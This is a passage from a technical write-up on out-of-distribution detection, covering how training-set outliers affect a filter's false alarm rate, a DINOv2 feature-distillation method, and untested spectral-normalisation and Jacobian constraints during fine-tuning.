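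The filter also depends on a clean training set. On a dataset of rock photographs, outliers such as a picture of a marble countertop pushed the threshold so high that the false alarm rate was still 52.5%. Lowering the threshold so that only 98% of the training images passed cut the rate to 27.9%.

The other solution, in the last row of the table, changes training but needs no extra network at prediction time. It takes features from a frozen DINOv2 teacher, removes the directions that separate the class means, and trains the classifier to predict both the label and what remains of the features. This encourages the classifier to keep information about the kind of image. The method nearly halved the ResNet-50's false alarm rate against other domains, but fine-tuning DINOv2 with itself as teacher lowered the rate only from 22.3% to 21.5%.

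Yang and colleagues did not test spectral normalisation or a Jacobian penalty in either set of experiments, so their results don't show whether a constraint during fine-tuning would preserve the pretrained features. SNGP's chatbot experiment only partly answers this for language models, because it normalised a single layer after the pretrained BERT. A direct test would fine-tune the same pretrained model with and without each constraint, then evaluate the frozen and fine-tuned features on both other domains and new classes. Since the frozen features already separate domains well, a penalty meant to preserve them might also work better if it targeted the frozen model's Jacobian instead of a fixed norm of 1.
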